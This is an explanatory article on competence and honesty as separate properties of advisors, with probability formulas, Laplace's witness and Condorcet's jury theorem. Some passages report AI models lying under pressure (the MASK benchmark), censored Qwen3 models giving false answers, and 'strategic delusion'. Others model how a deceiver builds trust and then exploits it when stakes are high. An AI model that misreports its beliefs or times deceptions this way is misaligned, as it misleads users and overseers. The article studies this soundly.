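# Competence and honesty as separate properties of an advisor

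## What is the difference between a competent advisor and an honest one?

An advisor is a person or AI system that answers a question for someone who uses the answer to make a decision. Doctors, surveyors, stock analysts, expert witnesses and chatbots are all advisors in this sense. Bad advice can come from a lack of competence, when the advisor doesn't know the answer, or from a lack of honesty, when the advisor knows it and says something else. Philosophers who study testimony and researchers who test AI models treat competence and honesty as separate properties because an advisor can have either without the other.

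The person who asks for advice usually sees only the report, and a false report looks the same whether it comes from ignorance or a lie. The cause still matters, because more training helps an ignorant advisor but may do nothing for a lying one. The distinction also applies to the theory of voting. In the jury theorem that the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785, the probability that a majority is right depends on the probability that each voter is right, and a voter may cast a wrong vote out of ignorance or deceit.

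### Truth, belief and report

When a surveyor inspects a house for damp, they form a belief about whether the walls are damp and then write a report for the buyer. The truth, the belief and the report are separate, and any two of them can disagree.

Competence, written *c*, is the probability that the advisor's belief on a question is true, whatever the advisor says. Honesty, written *h*, is the probability that the advisor's report matches that belief, whether or not the belief is true. Report accuracy, written *r*, is the probability that the report is true, whatever the advisor believes.

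Suppose the surveyor inspects 100 houses, forms the right view of 90 of them, and states their actual view in 95 of the reports. Then *c* is 0.90 and *h* is 0.95. An outsider could find *r* by rechecking the houses with a moisture meter and counting the true reports. This is tedious but requires only the reports and the houses, whereas finding *c* or *h* requires some access to what the surveyor thought.

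These are rates over many questions. On a single question, the advisor's belief is either true or false, and the report either matches that belief or doesn't, so there are four cases. In the table, a customer asks a mechanic whether the brake pads need replacing, and the pads are worn out in every case.

| | Competent here: believes the pads are worn | Mistaken here: believes the pads are fine |
|---|---|---|
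| Honest | Measures the pads, sees the wear and says so. The report is true. | Misreads the gauge and says the pads are fine. The report is false. |
| Dishonest | Is also selling the car, so says the pads are fine. The report is false. | Wants the work, so says the pads need replacing. The report is true. |

The mechanic who misread the gauge made a sincere error, which is a false report that the advisor believes. The mechanic selling the car and the one who invented a brake fault both made strategic misreports, which depart from the advisor's belief in order to influence the outcome. The invented fault turned out to exist, so anyone who checked the brake pads would score that mechanic's advice as correct, even though he lied and hadn't found the fault. A true report therefore doesn't prove that an advisor is honest or competent.

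Some speakers depart from their beliefs without any strategy. *Truthfulness* (Pocius, 2020) takes up the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between speakers who care what the truth is, whether to report it or to hide it as a liar does, and speakers who don't care. Someone who answers a yes-or-no question at random will match their own belief about half the time, so their *h* is near 1/2, whereas a committed liar's is near 0.

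### Laplace's witness

The idea of giving one speaker two separate probabilities is about two centuries old. Laplace (1902) devoted a chapter of *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* to how far one should believe a witness. The book is an English translation of a work he developed from a 1795 lecture.

Laplace imagined an urn that holds 1,000 numbers. Someone draws one, and a witness announces that it was number 79. Past experience shows that this witness deceives one time in ten. Laplace first assumed that the witness never makes mistakes, so only honesty was in question, and compared the two ways the announcement could have come about.

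- If the witness is telling the truth, number 79 came out (probability 1/1,000) and the witness reported it faithfully (9/10). Together that gives 9/10,000.
- If the witness is lying, some other number came out (999/1,000), the witness chose to deceive (1/10), and the lie happened to land on 79 out of the 999 numbers not drawn (1/999). Together that gives 1/10,000.

The truthful explanation is nine times as likely as the lying one, so the probability that number 79 really came out is 9/10, the same as the probability that the witness tells the truth.

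The match depends on the witness favouring no particular number when lying. Suppose the witness has placed a large stake on 79 and, when lying about some other draw, would name it one time in nine. A false announcement of 79 now has probability 111/10,000, and the chance that 79 came out falls to 9/120, or 7.5%. The witness lies as often as before, but more of the lies name 79. Laplace added that the same stake might make the witness more truthful when 79 does come out. Even if it made the truth certain then, the chance that 79 came out would rise only to 10/121.

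How far a witness can be believed also depends on how many different lies the witness could tell. Suppose an urn holds 999 black balls and one white one, and a witness who is honest nine times in ten sees a ball drawn at random and says it is white. A witness lying about a black ball can only call it white, so the chance that the ball was white is 9/1,008, or less than 1%.

Laplace only then allowed that the witness might also be mistaken. This gives four hypotheses, which are the four cells of the mechanic's table. In his mathematical treatment, *On the Probability of Testimonies*, he gave the witness one probability of not seeking to deceive and another of not being mistaken, which are *h* and *c* under other letters. He then multiplied them to weigh the hypotheses. An honest and correct witness has weight *hc*, an honest but mistaken one *h*(1 − *c*), a deceiving but correct one (1 − *h*)*c*,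 and a deceiving and mistaken one (1 − *h*)(1 − *c*).

He also calculated how often the mistaken liar tells the truth by accident. With two colours it happens every time, because the opposite of a false belief is true. With *n* tickets, the liar has to pick the right one from the *n* − 1 tickets he believes were not drawn, so it happens once in *n* − 1 attempts, or once in 999 for the urn of 1,000 numbers. Accidental truth-telling is therefore common only when there are few possible answers, as when a jury decides between guilty and not guilty.

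Laplace also applied the same two properties to assemblies. He wrote that the probability that an assembly decides well depends on the votes and on the "intelligence" and "impartiality" of its members. He thought that passions and private interests interfere too often for anyone to calculate this probability.

### Later versions of the distinction

In *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), the British philosopher Bernard Williams named two basic "virtues of truth", sincerity and accuracy. Sincerity means that "what you say reveals what you believe", which is close to *h*. Accuracy means doing the best one can to acquire true beliefs. It differs from *c* more than its name suggests, because it concerns effort and *c* is a success rate. In an example from a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, someone in a primitive society repeatedly shouts a warning that a bear is coming, but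 each time it is an enemy in a bear suit. The person is sincere and as careful as the circumstances allow, but wrong every time. The success rate seems more useful for choosing an advisor, while effort matters more when deciding whether to blame one.

*Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) makes a similar distinction. It argues that humans have mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation from others, and that a reliable informant must be both competent and benevolent. Benevolent here means intending to share genuine information with the audience, so a doctor who tells a kind lie doesn't qualify. Both properties vary with the topic and the situation. In the paper's example, one can generally trust Joan on Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one, even though she knows just as much about them then.

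Sperber and colleagues regard honesty as the greater worry. They argue that other people are mistaken no more often than we are and know things we don't, so we would benefit from relying on their competence even blindly, but their interests rarely match ours exactly. This reasoning fits conversation among equals better than expert advice, where one advisor may know far more than another and the client may be unable to tell which. The research they survey suggests that children grasp both properties early. Three-year-olds seem to prefer informants who are benevolent and competent, and by age four children can predict that a dishonest informant will say false things and that an incompetent one will be less reliable.

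For AI systems, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, put the relations into logical form:

- A system is honest if, whenever it states something, it believes it.
- It is undeluded if, whenever it believes something, that thing is true.
- It is truthful if, whenever it states something, that thing is true.

It follows that a system both honest and undeluded is truthful. In the notation used here, these are the extreme cases *h* = 1, *c* = 1 and *r* = 1. Evans and colleagues note that a system that believes nothing and says nothing trivially meets all three conditions, so anyone who wants useful advice must also require the system to answer questions. Evans and colleagues proposed holding AI systems to a standard of truthfulness rather than honesty. An outside body can check a statement against the world without first establishing what the system believes. Since no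 system can avoid every error, the standard would target "negligent falsehoods", statements the system could feasibly have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false.

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) use "accuracy" to mean agreement between a language model's belief and the truth, which is competence in the sense above, not report accuracy. They argue that many tests that claim to measure honesty actually measure accuracy, so a better-informed model looks more honest merely because it knows more. They scored the two properties separately across 27 models. Models trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) and, if anything, less honest (−0.60). The honesty scores come from prompts that gave the models a reason to lie, and the models date from early 2025 or before, so the size of the effect may not carry over to later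 ones. Still, the result would be hard to explain if competence and honesty were a single property.

### What the simple picture leaves out

The scheme treats a belief as a yes or a no, but real advisors are more or less sure. A forecaster who thinks rain is 55% likely and announces that it will rain has named the outcome they think more likely but overstated their confidence. Evans and colleagues accept that a statement that is probably true can still be unacceptable if its wording suggests far more confidence than it deserves. They want AI systems to be well calibrated, so that things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time.

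An advisor can overstate through either incompetence or dishonesty. Dormandy, in *Intellectual Humility and Epistemic Trust*, describes the intellectually arrogant person, who overrates their own ability to acquire knowledge. An arrogant forecaster sincerely believes their overconfident forecast, whereas a dishonest one may feign certainty to keep a client. Dormandy also counts the ability to convey knowledge to the listener as part of competence, which reveals a minor problem with the definition of *h*. If an expert explains their opinion so poorly that the report doesn't match their belief, *h* falls even though the expert hasn't tried to deceive anyone.

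True statements can also mislead. An estate agent truthfully says that a roofer repaired the roof last year but doesn't mention that it has leaked since. Judged sentence by sentence, the agent is honest. Williams thought that an account of deceit had to cover these cases because a listener "inevitably relies on more than what he said" (quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews). The AI definitions mostly leave out such cases. Ren and colleagues count only explicit falsehoods as lies, so a model that dodges the question has not lied. Evans and colleagues would let a system stay silent, though they suggest asking a system already known to be truthful whether a trusted third party would judge its earlier statement misleading. One could instead broaden "report" to include everything that the advisor leads the listener to believe. The definition of *h* would then cover the estate agent's omission,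 but scoring it would be much harder, since two listeners may draw different conclusions from the same sentence.

Self-deception is a harder case because a self-deceived advisor can pass a test of honesty. A salesman who has convinced himself that a worthless product is good reports his belief faithfully. Evans and colleagues describe an AI version called strategic delusion. If training rewards a system both for honesty and for making some false statement, the system can earn both rewards by coming to believe the statement. A developer might even induce the belief on purpose. Honesty stays at 1 while competence drops, and the system's sincere errors look like lies as a group because they favor whatever is rewarded. Williams's Accuracy handles this case better than a success rate does, since someone who believes whatever is rewarded has hardly done their best to find the truth.

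Evans and colleagues also imagine a company spokesperson who makes a statement they believe but other staff know to be false. The spokesperson is honest, yet one might well say that the company lied. Assigning a value to *h* therefore requires first deciding whether the advisor is the spokesperson or the company. The same problem arises for an AI product built from many interacting parts.

It is unclear whether some advisors have beliefs to compare with their reports. In 2021 Evans and colleagues thought it unclear what beliefs, if any, a language model such as GPT-3 could be said to have. They expected a good method of ascribing beliefs to identify ones that predict what the system does where it acts competently and that correspond naturally to the computations behind its behaviour. Ren and colleagues are more confident that models have beliefs in a meaningful sense, though they grant that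 belief in the human sense is still debated. They define a model's belief as the answer it gives when nothing pressures it to deceive, provided that this answer is consistent with its answers to related questions. If the answers are inconsistent, they record "no belief".

For those questions, *c* and *h* have no value but *r* still does, just as a thermometer has an error rate but no sincerity. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* quotes the philosopher Karen Jones, who held that people can rely on machinery but can trust only agents, "natural or artificial". Her wording allows an AI system to count as either machinery or an agent.

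## How do competence and honesty combine in what an advisor reports?

The accuracy of an advisor's reports, *r*, depends on the advisor's competence, *c*, and honesty, *h*. When a question has two possible answers, one can work out *r* from *c* and *h* by counting.

Take the surveyor who forms the right view of 90 houses out of 100 and states their actual view 95% of the time. Assume that they are as likely to misreport a right view as a wrong one. They then report 95% of the 90 right views faithfully, which makes 85.5 true reports. They misreport 5% of the 10 wrong views, and since a house is either damp or not, the opposite of a wrong view is true. That adds half a true report, for a total of 86, so *r* is 0.86. In symbols:

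*r* = *ch* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *h*)

The two terms are Laplace's weights for a witness who is honest and correct and for one who is lying and mistaken. He added them in the same way when the ball could only be black or white.

The formula is easier to use if one measures each property by its distance from chance. The quantity 2*c* − 1 is 0 for an advisor whose beliefs are no better than coin tosses, 1 for one who is always right and −1 for one who is always wrong. Multiplying out the formula gives *r* = 2*ch* − *c* − *h* + 1. Doubling that and subtracting 1 gives 4*ch* − 2*c* − 2*h* + 1, which factors:

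2*r* − 1 = (2*c* − 1)(2*h* − 1)

For the surveyor, 0.8 × 0.9 is 0.72, and *r* comes out at 0.86 again.

Laplace found the same kind of product for a story passed from one witness to the next. An advisor is like a chain of two witnesses, since the belief matches the truth with probability *c* and the report matches the belief with probability *h*. No factor in the product can be larger than 1, so the report's accuracy is never further from chance than the belief's.

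### Three advisors with similar scores

| Advisor | *c* | *h* | (2*c* − 1)(2*h* − 1) | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere novice | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.2 × 1 = 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Expert who often misreports | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.9 × 0.22 = 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Incompetent liar | 0.30 | 0.20 | −0.4 × −0.6 = 0.24 | 0.62 |

Someone who only checks reports against the facts can't tell the novice from the expert, since both are right about 60% of the time. The incompetent liar is right slightly more often than either, because most of the lies reverse a mistaken belief. This advantage depends on having only two possible answers. With four, and with errors and lies falling evenly on the alternatives, a lie that contradicts a false belief is true only one time in three. The incompetent liar's *r* then drops to about 0.25, the same as guessing.

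An *r* of 0.6 does limit what *c* and *h* can be. The report's accuracy can't be further from chance than the belief's, so *c* must be at least 0.6 or at most 0.4, and the same goes for *h*. If we assume that the advisor is above chance and usually honest, then both are at least 0.6, but that conclusion is weak and depends largely on the assumption.

The product also implies that training that raises *c* changes *r* by only 2*h* − 1 times as much. If the expert in the table learned the last 5% of the answers, *r* would rise from 0.60 to 0.61, whereas five more percentage points of honesty would raise it to 0.64. Training the incompetent liar would do harm. If *c* rose from 0.3 to 0.9 while *h* stayed at 0.2, *r* would fall from 0.62 to 0.26, because most of the lies would then replace true beliefs.

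### What a report is worth to someone who knows r

Suppose a listener knows *r* and initially thinks yes and no are equally likely. When an advisor with an *r* of 0.6 says yes, the odds on yes become 0.6 to 0.4, or 3 to 2. With an *r* of 0.95, they become 19 to 1. If a second advisor's errors are independent of the first's, the listener multiplies the odds from the two reports. This is the same as adding log(*r*/(1 − *r*)) to the log odds for each yes and subtracting it for each no, using that advisor's *r*.

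In *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, Shteingart, Marom and colleagues (2020) derive that when voters are all equally accurate, the strength of their combined evidence depends only on how many more of them said yes than no. Laplace had reached the same result for witnesses. If seven equally truthful witnesses affirm something and five deny it, the evidence is as strong as if two had affirmed it and none had denied it. If each witness is right 60% of the time, the probability that it is true is 0.69.

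Nitzan and Paroush (1982) proved in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* that when advisors differ in accuracy, the same logarithm is the weight each should have in a vote. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, considered a group of five independent members, two of whom are right 90% of the time and three 60%. Following one of the two best members gives the right answer 90% of the time, a plain majority vote 87.7%, and the best weighting 92.7%. The best weighting gives a 90% member more than five times the weight of a 60% member, so the three weaker members matter only when the two stronger ones disagree. A member's weight depends on their own accuracy, not on who else is in the group.

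Nitzan and Paroush had in mind people with identical objectives, such as the department heads of one firm, so nobody in their model had a reason to lie. A later paper, *The Significance of Independent Decisions in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, restates the result with its other conditions: the group knows its members' abilities, the members vote independently, and the two alternatives are symmetric. For honest members, *r* and *c* are the same number. But the listener's calculation uses only *r*, so the weights also work for liars, provided the listener knows each liar's *r* and it doesn't change in response to how the listener uses it.

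A liar's weight can be negative, because log(*r*/(1 − *r*)) is below zero when *r* is below 1/2. Romaniega Sancho (2021), in *On the Probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, points out that giving a voter a negative weight amounts to reversing the vote and counting it with a positive weight. This would be awkward in an election, and Romaniega Sancho restricted the weights to 1 or more so that nobody would formally lose their vote.

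Reversing a liar's reports can make a private listener much more accurate. Suppose that one of the two 90% members in the group of five always states the opposite of their belief, so their reports are right only 10% of the time. A listener who knows this can reverse those reports and still get the right answer 92.7% of the time, compared with 62% for a listener who thinks the member is honest and keeps the original weights.

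One can also put a value on a single report in bits, the unit of information. On a question where yes and no are equally likely, a report is worth on average

1 + *r* log₂ *r* + (1 − *r*) log₂(1 − *r*)

bits, which is 0 for a coin toss and 1 for a report that settles the matter. The value is the same for *r* and for 1 − *r*. An expert with a *c* of 0.95 who lies every time has an *r* of 0.05 and is worth about 0.71 bits per answer once the listener inverts the reports, exactly as much as an honest expert. The sincere 60% advisor is worth about 0.03 bits, roughly a twenty-fifth of that. So is the expert in the table who reports faithfully 61% of the time. That expert knows as much as the constant liar, but the listener has no way to tell which reports to reverse.

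An advisor who always lies is in effect speaking in code. Morris (2001) makes the same point in *Political Correctness* about speakers who change their wording to avoid giving a bad impression. If listeners can work out what the speaker means, the change in wording loses no information.

The listener still has to find out *r*, and Shapley and Grofman suggest using the person's track record. They describe this as a way to assess competence, but a track record gives *r*, which equals *c* only if the person is honest.

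How often advisors agree with each other doesn't show whether they are usually right or usually wrong. Laplace considered a tribunal of three judges who are unanimous in half of their cases. That rate fits judges who are each right 78.9% of the time and judges who are each right 21.1% of the time equally well, because people who are usually wrong about a yes-or-no question agree as often as people who are usually right. He chose the higher figure because he thought it "natural" to suppose that a judge is more likely to be right than wrong. A listener who suspects lying can't assume this, and has to check at least some answers against the facts.

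### Why inversion fails against a liar who expects it

The constant liar keeps lying even though the listener benefits from it. An advisor who wanted the listener to be wrong would notice this and change tactics.

The product formula extends to this case, because the listener's decision is one more link in the line. Let *t* be the probability that the listener acts on the report instead of on its opposite. If the listener's decision is right with probability *a*, then

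2*a* − 1 = (2*c* − 1)(2*h* − 1)(2*t* − 1).

Suppose that *c* is 0.95 and the listener always inverts the report, so *t* is 0. If the advisor keeps lying, the listener is right 95% of the time. The advisor therefore switches to telling the truth, and the listener, still inverting, is right only 5% of the time. If the listener responds by trusting the reports, the advisor goes back to lying. The listener can avoid this cycle by setting *t* to 1/2, which means ignoring the report and tossing a coin, and is then right half the time whatever the advisor does. The advisor can likewise set *h* to 1/2, which makes the listener right half the time however the listener uses the report. When both do this, neither can gain by changing strategy, and the report gives the listener 0 bits of information even though the advisor's own belief is right 95% of the time.

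The economist Vincent Crawford makes the argument more generally in *Deceived while Rational?* (2019). He considers a sender and a receiver with opposed interests, where sending a message doesn't itself lower the sender's payoff. If the message were informative, the receiver could use it to do better, which would leave the sender worse off. The sender would therefore prefer to send an uninformative message. In equilibrium, where each side is making its best response to the other, the receiver ignores what the sender says.

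Crawford illustrates the danger of inversion with an episode from Luo Guanzhong's novel *Three Kingdoms*. The defeated general Cao Cao can flee by an easy main road or by the awful Huarong Road. His pursuer Kongming waits in ambush on the Huarong Road and lights campfires there. Cao Cao takes the fires for a bluff, chooses that road and runs into the ambush. The fires truthfully showed where Kongming was, so Cao Cao would have escaped if he had believed them.

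The equilibrium argument implies that deception between enemies should never work, because they ignore each other's messages, yet it often does. Crawford raises this problem himself in *Lying for Strategic Advantage* (2003). Before D-Day, for example, the Allies set up a fake army in the Thames Estuary, and the Germans overdefended Calais while the real invasion went to Normandy. Crawford explains such cases by supposing that some players do not think the situation all the way through, so fully rational players exploit them without being fooled themselves. On this account, a listener may gain by inverting what a simple liar says, but a listener who inverts confidently is predictable, and a cleverer liar can exploit that.

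The argument also assumes that the two sides want opposite things. When their interests overlap, the advisor can convey some information. Crawford describes a result he proved with Joel Sobel in 1982, in which an advisor whose preferences differ somewhat from the listener's reveals only the range that the truth falls in. The closer their preferences are, the more the advisor can convey, though the advisor is still deliberately vague to some degree.

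### Lies that are not spread evenly

So far we have assumed that the advisor is as likely to misreport a true belief as a false one. Without that assumption, *c* and *h* don't determine *r*. Take an advisor who is right about 90 questions in 100 and misreports 10 of the 100 beliefs. If 9 of the misreported beliefs are true and 1 is false, *r* is 0.82. If all 10 are false, every report is true and *r* is 1. If all 10 are true, *r* is 0.80. An advisor who misreports mainly when sure of the answer will have an *r* near 0.80, and one who misreports mainly when unsure will have a higher *r*.

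A liar may also favor one answer, as Laplace's witness with a stake on number 79 does. Morris models an advisor who gets a signal about which of two states is true. The advisor may be honest, or may be biased and always announce the same state, like a financial advisor trying to offload surplus stock. Suppose that the advisor's view of a stock is right 90% of the time, that good and bad prospects are equally common, and that the advisor is as likely to be biased as honest. The client should then expect 70% of the recommendations to be right. But a biased advisor always says "buy", so "don't buy" comes only from an honest one and is right 90% of the time, while "buy" is right only 63% of the time. A client who treated both as 70% reliable would trust "buy" too much and "don't buy" too little.

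An advisor's honesty may also change once the client starts judging them by their past advice. In Morris's model, biased advisors say "buy" more often than honest ones, so saying "buy" damages an advisor's reputation even when the stock does well. An honest advisor, who shares the client's interests exactly, may therefore say "don't buy" about a stock they believe in, because it serves the client to keep listening to them. If reputation matters enough to the advisor, the advice conveys no information.

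What an advisor reports can also depend on the topic. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied language models from Chinese developers, who train them to censor politically sensitive subjects. On subjects such as Falun Gong and the Tiananmen protests, the Qwen3 models often refused to answer or gave false answers, but occasionally answered correctly.

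Casademunt and colleagues started with 960 questions on 12 such subjects and kept the 100 that one Qwen3 model had answered least accurately. They used 10 of these to tune their methods and 90 for the test, so the error rate on those 90 overstates the error rate on the subjects as a whole. The occasional correct answers are more informative than the error rate. One question asks which symbols people in China use to remember June 4, 1989, and the correct answers include candles and the image of Tank Man. A model is unlikely to produce these by chance, so at least some of the false answers do not seem to be due to ignorance. A general knowledge test that left out these subjects would not detect the problem, whatever *r* it gave.

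### When one answer matters more than the rest

Accuracy gives every question the same weight, but a client's questions rarely matter equally. Suppose a client asks 100 questions, and a wrong answer does 1 unit of harm on each of the first 99 and 1,000 units on the last.

If a sincere advisor is right 90% of the time, with errors equally likely on every question, the client's expected loss is 0.1 × 1,099, or about 110. A second advisor who answers the first 99 questions correctly and lies on the last is right 99% of the time, but the client loses 1,000, about nine times as much. A client who tossed a coin for every answer would lose about 550 on average.

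The log-odds weights make the problem worse. If the client calculates them from each advisor's overall accuracy, the second advisor gets about twice the weight of the first on every question, including the last one.

A liar has good reason to tell the truth at first. In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) models an advisor whose motives are uncertain and who becomes credible by consistently giving accurate and valuable information. In some situations, the advisor then benefits from exploiting that reputation. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) note that in models of this kind, advisors typically build trust first and exploit it later.

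In *The Rational Timing of Surprise* (1979), the political scientist Robert Axelrod treats a double agent as a resource that its owner risks exposing by using it. The best rule in his model is to wait until the stakes pass a threshold, which should not be too high because waiting has drawbacks too. In his example of a dice game, a player who takes the first roll, whatever it is, wins $7 on average. One who waits for a three or better wins $8.25, and one who holds out for a six loses $3. A deceiver who follows this rule may therefore act before the most important question arises. Axelrod also warns that leaders may be overconfident about predicting their opponents just when the stakes are high.

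MI5's *Agent GARBO* describes how Juan Pujol, the British double agent codenamed GARBO, and his case officer invented 27 sub-agents and fed their reports to German intelligence. In 1942 one of these invented agents correctly reported that a convoy in Mediterranean camouflage had left the Clyde. The letter was postmarked well before the Allied landings in North Africa, but the British had timed it to arrive too late to be useful. The Germans replied that they were sorry about the delay and that his last reports were "magnificent". On June 9, 1944, three days after D-Day, GARBO told them that the Normandy landings were a diversion and that the main attack would come in the Pas de Calais. The Germans kept 21 divisions there through July and August. A tally of accuracy would count each report as one answer, even though the true one did the Allies no harm and the false one helped them a great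 deal.

The Germans did not realize even then that GARBO had lied to them, and in late July they told him he had been awarded the Iron Cross. Ordinary error helps hide such lies. Benabou and Laroque (1992), in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, extended Sobel's model to advisors whose private information is sometimes wrong. Because an honest advisor also sometimes makes false announcements, the public can't be sure that any particular false announcement was a lie, and an opportunist can mislead the market repeatedly without being fully found out.

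The same ambiguity applies to the advisor who scored 99%. An honest advisor who knew the first 99 answers and was mistaken about the last would have the same score, and the client would lose the same 1,000. The liar has a *c* of 1 and an *h* of 0.99, while the honest advisor has a *c* of 0.99 and an *h* of 1. The client therefore can't determine competence or honesty from a single accuracy figure, and can't determine the losses without also knowing which questions the advisor got wrong.

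## What does Condorcet's theorem ask of advisors?

Someone who knows too little about several advisors' track records to weight their reports may simply follow the majority. Condorcet's jury theorem gives conditions under which this works. It applies to a panel (a group of advisors whose reports someone combines) that votes by majority on a question with two possible answers. An odd number of members rules out ties.

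The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states the theorem in terms of events *R*₁, *R*₂ and so on, where *R*ᵢ is the event that member *i* votes for the correct answer. There are two premises:

- Independence: whether one member is right gives no information about whether another is.
- Competence: every member has the same probability of being right, and it is greater than 1/2.

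If both premises hold, a correct majority becomes more likely as the panel grows, and its probability approaches 1. If the members are independent but each is right less than half the time, adding members makes a correct majority less likely, and its probability approaches 0.

| Members | Majority right if each member is right 60% of the time | Majority right if each member is right 40% of the time |
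|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 11 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 101 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

Even a tiny advantage over chance suffices if the panel is large enough. If each member is right 51% of the time, the majority is also right with probability 0.98, but this takes about 10,000 members.

### Why larger panels do better

Independent voters with the same competence behave like repeated tosses of one biased coin. By the law of large numbers, the share of heads in a long run of tosses settles near the coin's probability of heads. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the share of correct votes in a large panel likewise settles near 60%, and any share above 50% is a correct majority.

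With 101 members, the standard deviation of the share who are right is about 0.05. The majority is wrong only when that share falls at least two standard deviations below its expected value, which happens about 2% of the time. With 1,001 members, the standard deviation is about 0.015, and the majority is practically never wrong. If each member is right 40% of the time, the share approaches 0.4 as the group grows, and the majority is practically never right.

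Each enlargement helps, even when the panel is small, because the new members are more likely to correct a wrong decision than to overturn a right one. Suppose two members join a panel of three, and each member has a competence of 0.6. The newcomers change the outcome only if the original three were split 2–1 and both newcomers side with the minority. The original three are wrong by one vote with probability 0.288, and both newcomers are right with probability 0.36, so they correct a wrong decision 10.4% of the time. The original three are right by one vote with probability 0.432, and both newcomers are wrong with probability 0.16, so they overturn a right decision 6.9% of the time. The panel's chance of being right therefore rises from 64.8% to 68.3%. Whatever the panel's size, corrections are 1.5 times as likely as new errors, which matches the odds that a single member is right (0.6 to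 0.4).

The theorem requires members to be equally competent. Without that requirement, adding members can make the majority less accurate. If two people who are right 60% of the time join an expert who is right 90% of the time, the majority of the three is right only 79% of the time, because the newcomers can outvote the expert. If each new member is less competent than the last and their competence falls towards 1/2 quickly enough, the majority's accuracy can also fall towards 1/2. *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified* (Dietrich, 2008) assumes only that average competence stays above 1/2, which is enough for a very large panel to be almost certainly right. But under that weaker premise, a larger panel isn't always better than a smaller one.

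The competence premise is easier to meet when there are more than two possible answers. The political theorists Christian List and Robert Goodin proved in 2001 that if the answer with the most votes wins, each member need only be more likely to choose the correct answer than any particular wrong one. With four answers, it is enough for each member to have a 40% chance of choosing the correct answer and a 20% chance of choosing each wrong one.

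### Where beliefs would come in

The theorem uses only the events *R*₁, *R*₂ and so on, each of which is a match between a vote and the correct answer. It has no term for what a member believed or hoped to achieve. So the probability in its competence premise is *r*, the accuracy of the report, although the literature calls it competence. The sincere novice and the expert who often misreports both have an *r* of 0.60, so they would count as equally competent voters.

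Dietrich explicitly assumes that members vote for what they believe, so *r* equals *c*. But even a completely sincere panel can fail to meet the theorem's premises.

### Secret ballots do not make votes independent

Jurors who never talk to each other have still heard the same witnesses. If one witness lied convincingly, many jurors will make the same mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes such influences as common causes of votes. They include shared evidence, shared concepts and methods, and irrelevant conditions, such as a hot courtroom.

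A common cause creates a correlation between votes even though no vote influences another. One juror's error makes it more likely that the evidence was misleading, and therefore more likely that the next juror was wrong too. In an extreme example from Dietrich, 99 of the first 100 voters have got a question wrong, probably because the evidence was misleading, so one should expect the remaining voter to be wrong as well. Under the independence premise, the 99 errors would not change the probability that the remaining voter is wrong.

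The correct answer can itself be a common cause of whether jurors are right. Suppose half of defendants are guilty, and jurors are right 90% of the time when the defendant is guilty and 60% when the defendant is innocent. Each juror is right 75% of the time overall. But if we learn that one juror was right, guilt becomes more likely, and the chance that a second juror was right rises to 78%. If we already knew whether the defendant was guilty, learning that the first juror was right would not change the chance that the second was right.

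Theorists have therefore restated both premises as conditional on certain facts about the case. Conditional independence means that, given those facts, whether one member is right gives no information about whether another is. Conditional competence is a member's probability of being right given those facts, and the revised premise requires it to exceed 1/2 whatever the facts are. The original conclusion again follows from these two premises.

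The new competence premise is stricter, because *c* is an average over all the cases an advisor might face, and it can be high even if the advisor does badly on some kinds of case. Jurors who are right about 95% of guilty defendants and 45% of innocent ones are right 70% of the time on average if the two are equally common. A very large jury of such people would convict almost everyone, so it would be right only about half the time, compared with 70% for a single juror.

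### Why the two premises are hard to satisfy together

Dietrich argues that no choice of facts to hold fixed makes both premises reasonable at once. Independence requires fixing everything that influenced more than one vote. He includes the evidence, the jury's discussion, the room temperature and even birdsong outside the court, which might make the judges optimistic. But once all of this is fixed, some cases will be misleading, and in those cases members are more likely to be wrong than right. In one of his examples, an innocent defendant confesses to protect the real murderer. In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) imagine an innocent defendant who looks exactly like the murderer on CCTV footage. A juror would rarely get that case right, except perhaps through inattention.

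Averaging over many cases solves the competence problem, since most evidence isn't misleading. But the votes are then correlated again, because the evidence varies from case to case.

Dietrich points out that identifying the misleading cases in advance, so that the panel's vote can be ignored in them, can be at least as hard as answering the original question. For example, an observer may see that the evidence strongly suggests guilt and conclude that nearly every juror will vote to convict. The jurors' competence on this case is then close to 1 if the defendant is guilty and close to 0 if not, and the observer doesn't know which.

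The competence premise is easier to defend for a broad class of cases than for a single one. Dietrich argues that someone who was usually wrong across a natural class of questions could notice this and start reversing their own judgments, as a listener can reverse the claims of someone who always lies. But noticing requires feedback, and jurors, unlike weather forecasters, may never find out whether they were right.

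A narrowly worded question can also prevent conditional competence, even with good experts and honest evidence. Suppose a climate panel votes on whether global temperature will rise by 2.3 degrees. If the answer is yes, most members may well vote no, because the evidence is also compatible with 2.2 or 2.4. Their average competence is still high, because the answer is usually no, and in those cases nearly all of them will be right.

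Critics of the theorem have disagreed about which premise is wrong. The philosopher John Rawls doubted that votes could be independent enough, while David Estlund rejects the competence premise. On Dietrich's analysis both can be right, because Rawls's objection applies when the probabilities are defined over varying cases and Estlund's applies when they are defined for a fixed case.

### A large panel is only as good as its evidence

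Dietrich and Spiekermann (2010), in *Epistemic democracy with defensible premises*, proved a theorem meant to avoid this dilemma. The version they later called competence-sensitive assumes that members' votes are independent once all common causes are fixed, and it allows members to do worse than chance in some cases. Its competence premise is only that cases where members are above chance by a given amount are at least as common as cases where they are below chance by the same amount. For example, cases where members are right 70% of the time are at least as common as cases where they are right 30% of the time, and likewise for 60% and 40%.

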